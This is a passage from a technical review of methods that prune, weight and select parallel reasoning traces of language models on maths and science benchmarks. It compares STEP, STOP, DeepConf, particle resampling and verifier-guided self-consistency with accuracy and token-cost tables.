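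To train the scorer, Liang and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem in a set from HMMT 2012 to 2023, then chose 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces. They copied each trace's final label to all its steps, as Yu, Gao and Wang did for their value model. Incorrect traces tend to have more steps, so the training loss gives extra weight to steps from correct traces.

On HMMT 2025, correct traces tended to score higher than incorrect ones after 25% of their steps, and the two distributions moved further apart after 50% and 75%. Because these distributions pool traces from different problems, some of the separation may reflect differences in difficulty. Liang and colleagues also ran a stricter test that compared correct and incorrect traces for the same problem, with 256 traces per problem. Their scorer ranked more pairs correctly than the model's token confidence did, and it improved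 when given more of the trace. However, nobody knows during generation when a trace has reached 25% of its steps. A quarter of a long wrong trace also contains more text than a quarter of a short correct one, so the test doesn't quite match the choice STEP makes.

Like speculative rejection, STEP stops traces only when the GPU's memory is full, but it stops them one at a time, starting with the trace that has the lowest average step score. The number it stops depends on memory and trace length. If all 64 traces fit in memory, it stops none, even if their scores are low. The traces that finish vote on the answer, each weighted by its average score.

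Liang and colleagues average the scores because a single step's score is noisy, but averaging can misrank traces when a model corrects itself. Suppose one trace scores 0.2 for ten steps, then the model finds its mistake and the next ten steps score 0.9. The average is 0.55. Another trace scores 0.8 for twenty steps, then the model makes a serious error and the next five steps score 0.1. The average is 0.66, so STEP would stop the trace that has recovered and keep the one that is failing.

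### What pruning adds to the vote

Liang and colleagues found that STEP was more accurate than an unweighted majority vote among 64 complete traces for all three generators they tested. They credit both the pruning and the weighted vote. They also applied the same weights to all 64 traces without stopping any, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives percentage accuracy. GPQA is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

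| Generator and test | Majority vote, all traces | Weighted vote, all traces | Weighted vote after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 65.0 | 71.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 68.1 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0 | 75.8 | 73.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 67.1 | 68.5 | 68.2 |

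Pruning never raised accuracy here and lowered it slightly in five of the six comparisons, so the whole gain over the majority vote comes from the weights. Liang and colleagues don't count how many correct traces STEP stopped, but the loss appears small from the table. The largest difference, 2.5 points, is three answers out of 120 (four runs on 30 problems).

On HMMT 2025 with the 8-billion-parameter model, STEP's pruning cut the time per problem to 1,024 seconds, from 2,782 with majority voting. Traces in the majority vote spent 1,526 seconds waiting for memory, while those in STEP didn't wait at all, which accounts for 87% of the time saved. The other 13% came from generating fewer tokens and generating them faster.

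### Confidence and similarity as signals

Liang and colleagues criticize two other ways of choosing which traces to stop. DeepConf uses the model's confidence in its own tokens. It first completes 16 traces, notes the confidence level that the top 10% of them maintain, and stops any later trace that falls below it. Slim-SC removes traces that closely resemble others, to avoid generating the same reasoning twice. The table compares both with STEP on the HMMT problems of 2024 and 2025, with tokens in thousands and time in seconds per problem.

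| Method | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Tokens | Time | R1-distilled Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.9% | 1,810 | 2,055 | 62.9% | 2,015 | 2,891 |
| Slim-SC | 57.9% | 967 | 937 | 62.1% | 1,782 | 2,589 |
| DeepConf | 62.5% | 1,053 | 1,313 | 64.2% | 1,039 | 1,666 |
| STEP | 64.2% | 1,130 | 856 | 66.3% | 1,097 | 1,061 |

The STEP paper objects to using confidence because models are often confident when they are wrong. However, DeepConf sets its threshold separately for each problem, so confidence only needs to rank traces for the same problem well. In the paper's pairwise comparison, it ranked them less well than STEP's scorer did. DeepConf still did fairly well, beating the majority vote on HMMT with all three generators and using fewer tokens than STEP in 13 of 15 combinations of generator and test set.

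The objection to similarity is stronger, because correct traces may resemble each other simply by reaching the same answer by valid routes, and removing near-copies can then take away votes for that answer. If six of ten traces reach the right answer, 7, by almost the same argument and the other four give four different wrong answers, keeping only one of the six turns a clear win for 7 into a five-way tie. On GPQA, Slim-SC lowered accuracy for all three generators, by 0.9 to 4.0 points, but on the HMMT problems with Qwen3-4B it nearly halved the number of tokens without lowering accuracy.

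### Training a token to predict success

Bi and colleagues classify pruning methods by where their signal comes from and whether it is learned. External signals come from the written text or another model, while internal signals come from the generator's own computation.

| | Fixed rule | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| External | Similarity between traces (Slim-SC) | A separate PRM |
| Internal | Token confidence (DeepConf) | STOP |

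They argue that a learned internal signal should work best, because the hidden state contains information that the text loses and training can adapt the signal to the task. STEP also uses a learned internal signal, although they don't list it among their examples.

The paper's own method, STOP, has the generator write the first 2,048 tokens of each of 64 traces. It then appends a few specially trained tokens to each partial trace, and a small add-on to the model, active only during this step, turns those tokens' hidden state into a score. STOP discards all but the eight highest-scoring traces, which the generator then completes.

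Bi and colleagues' labels are better than STEP's. Each is the share of 32 rollouts that ended correctly. They left out problems that the model solved fewer than 4 or more than 28 times in 32 attempts. Producing the labels took 38 to 76 hours on eight GPUs for each generator. With one rollout per beginning instead of 32, final-vote accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of two problems.

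Their main measure is the average accuracy of the eight traces kept. Choosing eight at random would leave this accuracy unchanged on average, so any increase shows that the scores rank traces for the same problem better than chance. The next table averages their results over four mathematics competitions. The retrained PRM learned from the same labels as STOP.

| Generator | All 64 traces | Similarity | PRM | Retrained PRM | Confidence | STOP |
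|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B | 24.7% | 24.0% | 25.8% | 27.7% | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 42.3% | 41.0% | 42.1% | 43.4% | 43.5% | 47.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen3-8B | 68.4% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.6% | 64.4% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 69.0% |

STOP adds 3 to 5 points, and most other signals add little or nothing. Better labels account for more than half of STOP's lead over the original PRM with the smallest generator but much less of it with the larger ones, which supports the case for internal signals.

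STOP also cut token use by 68% to 81% on these competitions, but the scores contributed little to the saving. On AIME 2024, the smallest generator averaged about 12,200 tokens per trace. Stopping 56 of 64 traces at random after 2,048 tokens would have saved about 73% of the tokens, compared with 74% for STOP.

The figures also imply that STOP stopped most of the correct traces. In the same test, 30.1% of all traces were correct, or about 19 of 64 per problem. Of the eight that STOP kept, 37.9% were correct, or about three. It therefore stopped 84% of the traces that would have been correct and 89% of those that would have been wrong. Random choice would have stopped 87.5% of each. STOP's scores are informative, but most of the difference between success and failure arises after 2,048 tokens.

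To test the final vote, Bi and colleagues kept half of the traces rather than an eighth, varied the number they started with, and compared methods at equal numbers of tokens. STOP beat the unpruned vote at nearly all token budgets. It raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90%, or about two more problems out of 30. The other signals were less consistent. Pruning by confidence, for example, helped the smallest generator on AIME 2024 and hurt it on AIME 2025. In a 50-problem competition where a larger GPT-OSS model could also use software tools, two versions of STOP scored 42 and 43, compared with 39 without pruning, but a gap that small could be chance.

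How many traces to keep depends on the budget. On AIME 2024 with 2,048-token beginnings, the best share fell from about a half to a quarter as the budget grew, and with 4,096-token beginnings it fell to between a sixth and an eighth. Bi and colleagues fit a formula to these results:

1/γ = 11,700 × C^0.46 × P^0.40 / T^4.55.

Here γ is the share of traces to keep, C the total budget, P the length of the beginnings and T the typical length of a trace, with C, P and T in units of 1,024 tokens. The formula fits the paper's data well, but the data came from one generator and two test sets, with typical lengths of about 8,650 and 11,950 tokens. The exponent on T therefore reflects any difference between the two test sets, including their subjects. The formula also doesn't extend to much longer traces. For traces of 12,000 tokens, beginnings of 3,000 and a budget of 275,000, it recommends keeping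 about 30%. Doubling the trace length multiplies this share by 23, to about 700%, which is impossible.

### How a vote changes when traces are missing

A majority vote can return the correct answer even after pruning stops many of the correct traces. Suppose ten traces for the rectangle problem include four that correctly answer 7, five that answer 3 because they report the shorter side, and one that answers 8. The vote returns 3. If pruning stops two of the four correct traces, four of the traces that answer 3, and the one that answers 8, the vote returns 7 by two votes to one.

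The same pruning can do harm when the answers are distributed differently. In the next table, each correct trace survives independently with probability 1/2 and each wrong one with probability 1/6, and ties are broken at random.

| Answers among ten traces | Vote correct before pruning | Vote correct after pruning | A correct trace survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 5 with the same wrong answer, 1 with another | 0% | 78% | 94% |
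| 2 correct, 8 with different wrong answers | 100% | 52% | 75% |
| 1 correct, 5 with the same wrong answer, 4 with different ones | 0% | 22% | 50% |

In the second row, the correct answer needed only two votes to win because the wrong answers were scattered, and losing one of those votes usually leads to a tie or a loss. In the third row, pruning removes the only correct trace half the time, and then no vote can return the right answer. Coverage therefore falls, but accuracy still rises because the full vote was always wrong.

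With many traces, the correct answer wins after pruning if its share of the traces times its survival rate exceeds the same product for the most common wrong answer. In the AIME 2024 test with the smallest generator, correct traces survived STOP 1.42 times as often as wrong ones. If that ratio held on every problem, STOP would tend to reverse a wrong vote wherever the correct answer had at least 70% as many votes as the leading wrong one. A systematic error can break this rule. If the scorer gives especially high scores to traces that report the shorter side, they survive more often than other wrong traces, and pruning strengthens the wrong majority. Keeping only eight traces also makes the outcome depend more on luck, which may be why keeping a larger share worked better with small budgets.

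Some methods use the vote to decide which traces to stop. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) regularly collects a provisional answer from every unfinished trace, stops traces that deviate from the emerging consensus, and ends the process once the consensus is stable. It reports using over 25.8% fewer tokens than a majority vote, with competitive accuracy. In the first row of the table, this rule would tend to stop the four correct traces if the provisional answers were already split the same way. That wouldn't change the result of an unweighted vote, but it would prevent a weighted vote or traces that correct themselves from recovering the correct answer later.

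Adaptive Consistency generates complete traces one after another and stops sampling when the leading answer is unlikely to change. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) objects that such methods must finish every trace they start, including those that have become wasteful. However, finishing every trace gives one that makes an early mistake the chance to correct it later.

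## Selection rules that allow for wrong scores

Finishing every solution avoids wrong rejections but gives up the compute that early scores save. A search can instead keep selecting early and use a rule that does less damage when a score is wrong. It might choose partly at random, so that candidates with low scores are less likely to be kept but still have a chance. It might also gather more evidence about each candidate, estimate how far off each score could be, or save part of what it rejects. Researchers have tried all four, but some tested only whether a single selection improved, which is weak evidence about whether the final answer improves.

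### Choosing partly at random

Yu, Li and Wang drew candidates at random, favouring high scores, instead of keeping the eight with the highest scores. The draw uses a softmax, which gives a candidate with score s a chance proportional to e^(s/T). The higher the temperature T, the less the scores matter. The table gives the chance that each of four candidates is drawn first.

| Score | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
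|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70.4% | 31.3% | 25.6% |
| 0.8 | 25.9% | 28.3% | 25.4% |
| 0.6 | 3.5% | 23.2% | 24.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 17.2% | 24.1% |

At T = 10, scores barely affect the draw. A candidate with a score of 1 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. At T = 0.1, a candidate with a clearly higher score is much more likely to be drawn, but candidates with nearly equal scores have similar chances. In the triathlon example, a PRM scored two wrong lines just above two correct ones, so keeping the top two loses both correct lines. Drawing two different lines at T = 0.1 keeps at least one correct line 77% of the time.

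Yu, Li and Wang applied the rule to selections from value-guided searches with DeepSeekMath 7B, b = 8 and K = 64. They measured how often a selection kept at least one valid candidate. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, over keeping the eight highest scores.

| Problems | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 2.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Held-out Level 4 | 8.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
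| Held-out Level 5 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 11.2 |

So a nearly blind draw kept a valid candidate more often than the value model's ranking did, most clearly on difficulty levels missing from its training data. The scores may still have been better than chance, because a varied selection is more likely to include at least one valid candidate. Suppose the 64 candidates form eight families of eight, each continuing one parent, and four families contain only valid candidates while the other four contain none. Scores within a family are so similar that the top family takes all eight places. If the value model puts a valid family on top 75% of the time, the ordinary rule keeps a valid candidate 75% of the time. A blind draw does so 99.8% of the time, but on average only half of its survivors are valid, compared with 75% under the ordinary rule.

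If every selection in a search ignored the scores, each surviving solution would be an ordinary sample from the generator. Eight survivors could cover no more problems than eight independent solutions, and fewer if they shared early steps, even though the search would write about eight times as many steps. On MATH, independent sampling had already overtaken value-guided search at four solutions, so a search that mostly ignored the scores might still improve on one that followed them. But a user could get the same benefit with less computation by sampling independently.

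A lower temperature might combine some guidance with some protection. Yu, Li and Wang did not run complete searches at any of these temperatures, and they tested each selection on candidates that the ordinary rule had produced, so it is unknown whether the gains carry over to coverage.

### Resampling in proportion to the score

Particle methods also choose at random, but they adjust the number of copies of each partial solution. Fadeeva and colleagues tested one called twisted sequential Monte Carlo, following a 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues. It starts with N partial solutions, called particles, and the generator writes one more step for each. A scoring model estimates the success probability Q of the longer partial solution, and the particle's weight is

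w = Q after the step / Q before the step.

The method then draws N particles with probabilities proportional to their weights. A particle may be drawn several times or not at all. Suppose four particles change as follows.

| Q before | Q after | Weight | Expected copies | Chance of at least one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 68% |
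| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 22% |

The third particle has a higher score than the second but the same weight, because that score already counted in earlier rounds. Using the ratio prevents the same score from counting again at every step and lets errors cancel. If a wrongly high score triples a particle's expected copies and the next score returns to the right level, the next weight is one-third, which removes the surplus on average. If the error persists, the surplus copies remain. The draw can also eliminate a valid particle permanently, as beam search can.

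However, one overrated particle takes over more slowly than one would in a narrow beam. If 24 of 25 particles have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 3, resampling gives that one about 2.8 copies on average. In a beam with K = 64 and b = 8, one parent's continuations can fill every place in a single step.

The method generates about as much text as N independent solutions because each particle gets one new step at a time. Fadeeva and colleagues compared 25 particles with a weighted vote among 25 independent solutions on five sets of mathematics, science, commonsense and logic problems, using four combinations of generator and scoring model. The particle method's average final-answer accuracy was 1.2 points higher in one combination and 1.1 to 5.5 points lower in the other three. These results give no evidence that resampling during generation is better than weighting the solutions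 afterwards.

### Testing each candidate with a rollout

A search could also try to improve the scores before it selects. Yu, Li and Wang had the generator complete every candidate once and scored the completed solution with the same value model. If v is the candidate's own score and r is the score of its completion, the search ranks candidates by

λr + (1 − λ)v.

With λ = 1, the ranking uses only the completed solutions. Ranking this way kept a valid candidate more often than the ordinary scores did, by 1.8 percentage points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH, 6.0 on held-out Level 4 and 2.5 on held-out Level 5. Mixing the two scores worked less well. On MATH, the result was worse than with no rollout by 0.8 points at λ = 0.5 and 0.3 points at λ = 0.75. These figures again measure single selections, not the share of problems solved.

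A single rollout is weak evidence even with a perfect check. If two candidates have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and each gets one rollout, the better candidate scores higher 48% of the time, the worse one scores higher 8% of the time, and they tie 44% of the time. Here the value model replaces the check, so it may also overrate a completed solution with a wrong answer. A plausible mistake that inflated the score halfway through can also inflate the score at the end.

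The result of a single rollout depends partly on chance, which also makes the selection more random, so part of the gain may come from hedging rather than better evidence. Drawing candidates almost at random, at T = 10, did better on three of the four sets and was only 0.2 points behind on GSM8K.

It also takes far less computation than using rollouts. In a ten-step solution, a rollout from the first step takes nine more steps, one from the second takes eight, and so on. The rollouts add 45 steps to the ten that the search writes for each of its K places, so the search writes 5.5 times as much text. Snell and colleagues had similarly found that looking a few steps ahead was usually a poor use of computation.

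### Estimating how wrong a score may be

A softmax treats every score as equally reliable. A better rule would take more risks where the scoring model was trained on few similar examples. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, trained a value model to produce a range of possible scores for each partial solution, with a wider range for unfamiliar text.

The model computes

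v = xb + x(W + W₀)ζ.

Here x is the model's internal representation of the partial solution, and xb is the ordinary score. W₀ contains fixed random numbers, and ζ is a random vector with ten entries. Training adjusts W to cancel W₀ on the training solutions. For partial solutions similar to these, the second term is small and the score hardly changes with ζ. For unfamiliar text, the cancellation fails and the score varies with ζ. The model reads each partial solution only once, so each additional score requires only one small multiplication.

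To select candidates, the search draws a random ζ, scores all candidates with it and keeps the one with the highest score. It repeats this until it has b different candidates. If the draws keep returning candidates it has already chosen, it fills the remaining places at random. Yu, Li and Wang call this procedure group Thompson sampling, after a classic rule for choosing among options with uncertain rewards.

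Suppose candidate A has an average score of 0.8 and B has 0.7. If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 and their errors are independent, B scores higher than A in about one draw in 5,000. If B's standard deviation is instead 0.2, B scores higher 31% of the time. A softmax at T = 0.1 selects B 27% of the time in both cases, because it uses only the difference in average scores.

Yu, Li and Wang tested the method in complete searches on GSM8K with Mistral 7B and K = 8b. The table shows coverage.

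| Complete solutions | Independent sampling | Ordinary value-guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

With one survivor, hedging lowered coverage by 7.6 percentage points, because a random choice sometimes replaced the best candidate and the search could not keep both. With 8 or 16 survivors, keeping a variety of candidates helped more than making a good single guess. Hedging also helped when only the number of candidates grew. With 16 survivors and 256 candidates, its coverage was 5.5 percentage points higher than that of ordinary search, which had fallen as candidates were added.

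At equal numbers of steps, however, uncertainty-aware search covers fewer problems than independent sampling, even at the smallest size. With one survivor, the search covers 67.8% of problems, while eight independent solutions cover 84.7% in about as many steps. A search with two survivors takes about as many steps as 16 independent solutions, which cover 90.8%, slightly more than uncertainty-aware search covers with 16 survivors.

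Some of the gain must come from randomness, because coverage was lower when Yu, Li and Wang just kept the candidates most likely to have the highest score than with random draws. Adding the standard deviation to the average score, another common way of favouring uncertain options, did worse than ignoring uncertainty. This method keeps a candidate with an extremely uncertain score even if its average is poor. The experiments didn't test random draws from a softmax over ordinary scores, so they don't show how much the uncertainty estimates add to randomness alone.

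The method also can't detect a wrong score when the estimated uncertainty is low. In the rectangle problem, the line that makes the sides add up to 10 differs by only one number from the line that makes them add up to 20. If the value model represents the two lines almost identically, it will give them similar scores with equally narrow ranges. Yu, Li and Wang acknowledge that a prediction with low uncertainty may still be wrong. They write that uncertainty estimates are ineffective where value models perform poorly, as on MATH, and that improving the value model should come first there. Ordinary value-guided search also fell furthest behind independent sampling on MATH.

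Park and colleagues' calibrated PRM also estimates uncertainty, but its main use was to decide how many samples a problem gets.

### Rewriting part of a rejected solution

Selective regenerative decoding, which Pu and colleagues compared with speculative rejection, keeps the beginnings of some solutions that ordinary rejection would delete. With ten solutions and the default settings, it keeps the five with the highest reward-model scores, discards the bottom three and rewrites the endings of the other two. It scores each of those two at regular intervals and starts the rewrite just before the first drop in score. The generator writes the new ending at a higher temperature, and the method keeps the revised solution only if it ranks high enough among the remaining solutions.

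The method discards the bottom group permanently, so it can recover only part of the rejected work. The rewrite also depends on the same reward model to find the mistake. If that model gives a high score to the line that makes the rectangle's sides add up to 20, the rewrite keeps the line, and the new ending will probably fail too. If the score drops at a correct but unusual step, the rewrite deletes it.

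Pu and colleagues derive a gain in efficiency over rejection without rewriting:

1 + ρ × p_M / p_H.

Here p_H is the share of solutions kept immediately, p_M is the share sent for rewriting, and ρ is the chance that a rewritten solution is then kept. On MATH500 with ten solutions, p_H was 0.522, p_M was 0.148 and every rewritten solution was kept, which gives 1.28. With 30 solutions the figure was 1.36. However, a solution counts as a success if it ranks in about the top half, so five of the ten succeed even if all ten are wrong. The formula therefore doesn't show that the method needs 22% fewer samples to find a correct answer.

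The gain in final-answer accuracy was much smaller. As the comparison with speculative rejection showed, rewriting added 0.4 points on MATH500 with ten solutions per problem. Accuracy was lower when the generator wrote several new endings and the reward model chose the best. It was 52.2% with three endings, 49.1% with five and 52.4% with ten, compared with 54.4% for a single rewrite. Writing ten endings also raised the number of tokens from 2,166 to 3,819.

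The best rule for accepting a rewrite may depend on the quality of the scores. Pu and colleagues got their best results on MATH500 by ranking rewritten solutions against all the others. On GPQA, comparing each rewritten solution only with its own earlier version worked better, giving 32.4% compared with 29.7%. They attribute this to a less reliable reward model, which makes comparisons between different solutions riskier. But judging from the percentages, the test probably had 148 questions, so the difference is only about four.

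### Accepting one step at a time

Verifier-guided self-consistency, the method of Fadeeva and colleagues, combines hedging with two kinds of score. It builds each solution separately. For every step, the generator proposes a continuation, and the method accepts it with probability

w = (V × Q)^α.

V estimates whether the new step is correct, Q estimates the success probability of the partial solution that includes it, and α sets how strongly the scores count. If the method rejects a proposal, the generator writes another, up to five in total. If all five are rejected, the method draws one of them with probability proportional to w/(1 − w). It builds five solutions this way and chooses the answer by a vote in which each solution counts equally.

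For the rectangle, suppose the line that sets up the equation has V = 0.95 and Q = 0.6, and the start of the list of trials has V = 1 and Q = 0.05. V alone would favour the list. With both scores and α = 1, the method accepts the equation 57% of the time and the list 5%. The paper reports a real case of this problem on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, where a beam search that used only V kept calculating further terms of a sequence, each scored about 1.000, and never reached the divisibility argument that the proof needed.

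Because the method builds the five solutions separately, one overrated step can affect only one of the five votes. With α = 10, the rule is so selective that it accepts even the equation only 0.4% of the time, and so it nearly always chooses from five rejected proposals. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at α = 10, the method rejected all five proposals at 67% of steps on average, ranging from 20% on MATH to 83% on a set of commonsense questions.

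Fadeeva and colleagues prove that the method closely follows the distribution that the scores define, even with few proposals. That is a guarantee about sampling, not about correct answers. A second result shows how much wrong scores can change the distribution. If the logarithm of a complete solution's score is off by at most δ, the probability of any set of solutions changes by at most

tanh(αδ/2).

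For errors of about 10% (δ = 0.1), the limit is 5 percentage points at α = 1 and 46 at α = 10. Relying more on the scores therefore also makes their errors more harmful.

The table gives average percentage accuracy over the five problem sets, with α fixed at 10. The beam search uses Q and chooses its answer by a vote among the five solutions it has left. The first three columns use Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B or a version of it retrained to estimate Q. The last column uses ReProbe, two scoring models of about 20 million parameters each that read the generator's internal activity.

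| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ReProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 25 independent solutions | 56.2 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 55.5 |
| Weighted vote, 25 independent solutions | 59.4 | 55.3 | 70.2 | 55.0 |
| Beam search | 60.7 | 61.1 | 66.8 | 52.3 |
| Particle method | 57.5 | 56.5 | 69.1 | 49.5 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 63.1 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 54.9 |

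The method beats beam search and the particle method in all four columns, but beats the weighted vote in only two. With the best α for each column, it would lead the best alternative by 0.2 points with Gemma and 0.7 with ReProbe. Its largest lead over the weighted vote was with Llama, where it also used more than twice as many tokens, about 33,000 per problem compared with 15,300.

With Qwen, verifier-guided self-consistency led the weighted vote when both used about the same number of tokens, but the lead depends on how the weighted vote combines step scores. Weighting each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores raises the weighted vote from 59.4% to 61.1%. On MATH alone, verifier-guided self-consistency led the weighted vote using products by 0.6 points with Qwen, 9.7 with Llama and 1.2 with Gemma, and trailed it by 1.3 with ReProbe.

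The method's selection rule seems to matter more than combining the scores. With Qwen and α = 10, the method scored 61.8% using V alone, 62.4% using Q alone and 63.1% using both. Beam search with a vote scored 57.0%, 60.7% and 60.8% with the same three signals. In a beam search that returned only its top solution, combining the scores lowered the result from 58.7% with Q alone to 53.6%.

Generating separate solutions doesn't protect against an error that the scoring model repeats in all of them. One ScienceQA question asks whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. The PRM gave higher scores to solutions based on a connection in meaning. A majority vote among independent solutions gave the right answer, while the weighted vote and verifier-guided self-consistency gave the wrong one.

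Fadeeva and colleagues also added random noise to the scores and found that their method was relatively stable. But the error in the dictionary question does not average out over several solutions the way random noise mostly does.

The method needs more scoring than most. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that it takes 290 trillion arithmetic operations per problem with Qwen and α = 10, compared with 253 trillion for the weighted vote and 45 trillion for the majority vote. They assume that V and Q share most of one scoring model's work, but the experiments used two separate 7-billion-parameter models, which would raise the total to roughly 470 trillion.

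### Results at larger budgets

Verifier-guided self-consistency has the best evidence of avoiding a decline in accuracy as the budget grows. Fadeeva and colleagues raised the number of solutions and the maximum number of proposals per step together from one to eight, and compared this with votes among up to 64 independent solutions. Beam search guided by step correctness began to lose accuracy when it kept about five partial solutions on OlympiadBench and three on ScienceQA. Verifier-guided self-consistency remained among the best methods at nearly every budget. Each test used only 100 problems, so gaps of a few points mean little. The budgets were also well below the 256 candidates at which Snell and colleagues often found beam search less accurate than best-of-N.

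Accuracy also depends on how a fixed budget is divided between solutions and proposals. When the product of the two numbers was 36, accuracy was usually best with six or nine solutions. Fewer solutions weaken the vote, and more leave too few proposals for the scores to guide each step.

The accuracy of selective regenerative decoding on MATH500 rose from 54.4% with ten solutions to 64.0% with 100. But Pu and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-N can be more accurate on GPQA at large budgets, where it benefits from finishing more candidates.

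Coverage is harder to recover. With 32 complete solutions on GSM8K, uncertainty-aware search covered 4.2 percentage points more problems than ordinary value-guided search. In earlier experiments by Yu, Li and Wang, ordinary search trailed independent sampling by about 10 points with the same number of solutions. If the gap was similar here, uncertainty-aware search still trailed sampling by about 6 points, and sampling overtook it at about sixteen solutions instead of about eight.

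Fadeeva and colleagues report that verifier-guided self-consistency covered 84% of 100 MATH problems, compared with 80% for independent sampling, at α = 10. Its solutions were also more varied than those from beam search, though less varied than independent ones. The 80% probably comes from five independent solutions, since 25 should cover more. If so, verifier-guided self-consistency generated about five times as many tokens to gain 4 points, and independent sampling with the same number of tokens might have covered more problems.
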